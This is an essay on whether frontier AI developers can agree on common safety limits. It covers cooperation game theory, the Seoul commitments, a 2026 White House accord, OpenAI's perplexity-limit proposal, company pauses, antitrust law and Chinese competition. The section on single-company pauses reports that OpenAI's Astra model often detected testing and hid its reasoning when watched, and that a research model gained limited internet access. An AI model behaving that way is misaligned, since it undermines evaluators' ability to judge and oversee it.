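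Developers that oppose a federal AI bill have an advantage over those that support it, because they need to help stop it at only one stage. A bill must pass the House, usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majority in the Senate at 56 to 44, so its leaders will need at least four Republicans to reach 60.

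## Whether many developers can agree on common limits

If Congress passes none of its AI bills, limits on frontier AI in the United States will depend on state laws, pressure from officials and agreements among developers. An agreement doesn't need 60 Senate votes, but every company that could undermine it has to join and comply. Each additional developer makes that less likely, although other conditions can matter more than the number of developers.

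### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, treat careful development as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. To cooperate, a company only has to keep its safety investment at an acceptable level, and it can still compete in everything else.

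Their example has two companies. A company receives a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. If p is its confidence that the other will be careful, being careful pays when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Companies are therefore more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from shared caution (a higher a), lose less by being careful alone (a higher b), gain less by cheating (a lower c), or expect a worse result if everyone cheats (a lower d).

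Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 10 if both companies are careful (a), 0 if only it is careful (b), 12 if only it cuts corners (c) and 4 if both cut corners (d). Cutting corners is then better whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful doesn't help. If fines or lost customers reduce c to 8, the company does better by being careful once it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. If being careful alone is also less harmful, so that b is 2, it needs to be only more than half sure.

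A careful developer may need all its close rivals to be careful too, which is harder to be sure of when there are more of them. Suppose it is 90% sure of each rival and they decide independently. It is then 73% sure of all three if it has three rivals, 66% sure of four and 59% sure of five. If each company needs to be two-thirds sure, an agreement can hold among four developers, who each have three rivals, but not among five. If half sure is enough, it can hold among seven. A company that loses less by being careful alone doesn't need to be as sure of its rivals, and in this example, reducing that loss enough to lower the threshold from two-thirds to half does as much good as removing three developers.

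Real companies react to one another. Askell and colleagues point out that trust can grow or collapse in cycles, because a company that loses another's trust has reason to trust it less in return. So one broken promise can undo an agreement among many companies. Askell and colleagues also expect agreement to be harder when companies disagree about the danger, or when the leading companies are close together, since a small advantage then matters more. Very rapid progress would make agreement harder still, because companies would have little time to build trust or punish cheating.

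Developers also find it harder to check on one another as the group grows, because the number of pairs rises from one among two developers to 66 among twelve. A shared inspector can offset much of this increase, since it needs only twelve relationships, one with each developer.

American nuclear operators have something close to common limits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, dozens of utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. According to Askell and colleagues, observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. Having many members did not prevent that agreement, but nuclear operators weren't racing to build a new kind of reactor before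 their competitors.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum pays for independent safety research, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share some safety information, though *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that very few details of this arrangement are public. The forum sets no limit on what its members may build. It shows that Microsoft and Google have been willing to cooperate on safety when they had to give up little.

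In May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They included Chinese, French, South Korean and Emirati developers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it for intolerable risk. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

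About a dozen of the twenty companies had published frameworks by early 2025, including the leading American developers. xAI published only a draft before the deadline and a finished version that August. Mistral had still published none by mid-2026, according to the AI Safety Index. Publishing was the easiest part of the promise. Another part could stop a project, but Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause in February 2026, and other developers have weakened theirs. Nobody had the power to penalise any of these companies.

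Governments have also asked for less over time. The first summit in the series, in Britain in 2023, focused on safety. The 2026 New Delhi declaration instead stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, as MeriTalk reported.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Mark Zuckerberg was the main author of the most recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before executives met President Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support, and Trump and six executives signed the accord that day.

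Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
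3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord has no penalties, no deadline and no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. It also has no common auditor or standard test, as Business Standard points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Evidence from credit ratings and vehicle inspections suggests that auditors might then compete by being lenient. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fix this.

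Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he might appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that some of the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Signing changed little for those companies. An independent board committee and an outside auditor would be a real change for xAI, which scored an F for governance in the AI Safety Index, if it follows through.

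Zuckerberg signed for Meta and Huang for Nvidia. The other four signatories were Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president, Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Google, Amodei and Pichai. All of these companies except Nvidia are frontier developers. Nvidia mainly sells them processors, so it would lose money from a limit on computing power but almost nothing from an audit requirement.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* still listed both as non-signatories at the end of that week. Microsoft's reason is unclear, but it can't be a general dislike of voluntary commitments, because the company had joined the Frontier Model Forum, made the Seoul promise and signed Europe's code of practice. Its absence leaves a gap because Microsoft and Amazon rent data centres to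 OpenAI and Anthropic, and so could help check how much computing power those companies use.

Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to". That aim probably explains why he got six signatures so quickly and why the text requires so little. Meta had refused Europe's code and was unlikely to draft something stricter. The episode partly supports both sides of the 2023 argument, because a very large developer organised an agreement within days but kept any limit on speed out of it.

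### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on development itself. Developers would measure their models by log-perplexity, on which lower scores are better, and promise not to go below an agreed score until they could understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI has reached about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Altman backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). However, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no reports of other developers agreeing to it.

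A perplexity limit could treat equally good models differently. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's −log p values add up to 80. The score is the average of these values per token, so a developer that cuts the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.80, and one that cuts it into 120 scores 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second developer but not the first. Scoring per character would remove this difference.

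Other problems are harder to solve. Companies train on different data and test on different texts, and OpenAI's test consists of its own private code. A company could also stay within the limit while improving its model through post-training, which the measure doesn't capture.

A limit would also stop the leader first. Developers with weaker base models could keep improving them until they reached the limit, so they have good reason to accept one, while the leader would give up part of its advantage. OpenAI is one of the leaders and proposed a limit anyway, but Pachocki did not say what level it should be set at. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman had already presented his staff with three proposals for slowing the industry in October, and that it would be hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

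### Pauses by single companies

Several developers slowed down in 2026 without an agreement. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then resumed training those models without live internet access.

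These pauses delayed OpenAI but didn't settle whether its models were safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

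Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei calls this wait an experiment, and it doesn't apply to safety and security research.

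Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and the delay doesn't restrict its rivals. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The delay may still be worthwhile for protecting Anthropic's own models, since no one can steal a model that it hasn't yet trained.

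Investors did not punish Anthropic, whose shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cautions that the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the shares that day. It adds that the news was partly old because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors. In the filing, the company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

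Rivals have copied Anthropic's openness more readily than its delays. Alberto Romero notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called in September for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, Altman said OpenAI would admit them too. Amodei also claims that other companies adopt Anthropic's good practices once job candidates start to mention them. Both cases support hopes for a "race to the top". But a company that lets in evaluators gives up only some privacy, whereas a long delay could make it lose its lead.

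### Antitrust law

AI developers that agree to slow down together may break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by their effects on competition. People harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence under American antitrust law. An American engineering society barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, because the law assumes that competition is good for the public and doesn't let an industry decide otherwise. An AI developer that defended a joint pause by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. Approval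 from officials wouldn't necessarily protect it either. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that government employees had tacitly approved it.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists several ways developers could cooperate. Their risks differ greatly, but the ratings below are approximate because the law on such agreements between AI developers is untested.

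| Form of cooperation | Likely legal risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's released models | Low | Little, if each company remains free to act on the results |
| Reporting accidents and near misses | Low | Reports could reveal release plans |
| Sharing processors or building test models together | Moderate | Companies could learn each other's costs and methods |
| Setting common safety standards | Moderate | Standards could shut out smaller rivals |
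| Pausing development together | High | Companies would be restricting their output |

The most useful kind of agreement for slowing the race therefore carries the most legal risk. In the scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, a developer that found a dangerous capability would stop the relevant work and notify its rivals, who would stop too. Even if a court eventually allowed this, company lawyers might advise against it. Google has particular reason to be careful, because a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Here size makes an agreement harder, because a court will worry more about a restriction when the companies hold most of the market.

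Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. That December, the US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* proposes new guidance and legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. A 1984 law, for example, lets companies that register a joint research project avoid triple damages in antitrust suits, and a 2015 law protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Similar protection would help with testing and incident reports. A joint pause would need a broader exemption, which companies could misuse to limit supply and raise prices.

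A law that limits every developer avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. They may also lobby for it together. Antitrust law therefore gives companies that want to slow down a reason to support legislation instead of a private agreement.

### Checking that others keep their word

Developers won't hold back for long if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original training schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work during its 14-day wait. The company may be keeping its promise, but a rival deciding whether to follow would have to take its word for it.

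Outside evaluators could provide better evidence, but secrecy limits them. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff in 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the published report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help other developers speed up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also doubts that evaluators have received the full "employee-like access" that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

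An inspector who reports only whether a company has kept within a limit could solve part of this problem, if every company trusts the inspector. Limits on computing power are the easiest to check, since large data centres are hard to hide and their owners know how many processors are running. Limits on research methods are harder to check, because a small team can test a new idea on relatively few processors.

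In their letter to the American government, employees of the frontier companies asked for tools of this kind but didn't call on companies to slow down yet. More than 1,300 people had signed it by the time Fist and Khan wrote *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. It is easier for companies to agree to prepare for a slowdown than to slow down now, because nobody has to give up a lead until the tools exist.

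### Developers outside the United States

American developers can hold a common limit only for about as long as their lead over the best developer that doesn't join. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI figures showing that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. It adds roughly two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. Amodei puts the lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A joint pause of two or three months would be well within these estimates, but a two-year pause would exceed them.

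But Chinese developers might also slow down if American ones did. They learn from American models, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change.

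The same figures give a rough estimate of how a limit on computing power would affect the American lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. American developers that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead, and those that gave up three-quarters would lose about six and a half. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are uncertain, and giving up three-quarters would nearly eliminate a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept learning from American models as before. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data available to distillers by 90% or more, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

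This makes competition from China a weaker objection to a short American limit than many politicians suggest, but a strong objection to a long pause. It also weakens the case for blaming Microsoft and Google, because even a limit that every American company accepted would last only until Chinese developers caught up.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal from AI Futures Project for a longer pause, in which the US and China would stop frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate checks against cheating. Only the two governments would need to agree, however many companies they regulate. Neither has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, and China's state-run *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, though Chinese diplomats have been promoting a global organisation for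 cooperation on AI.
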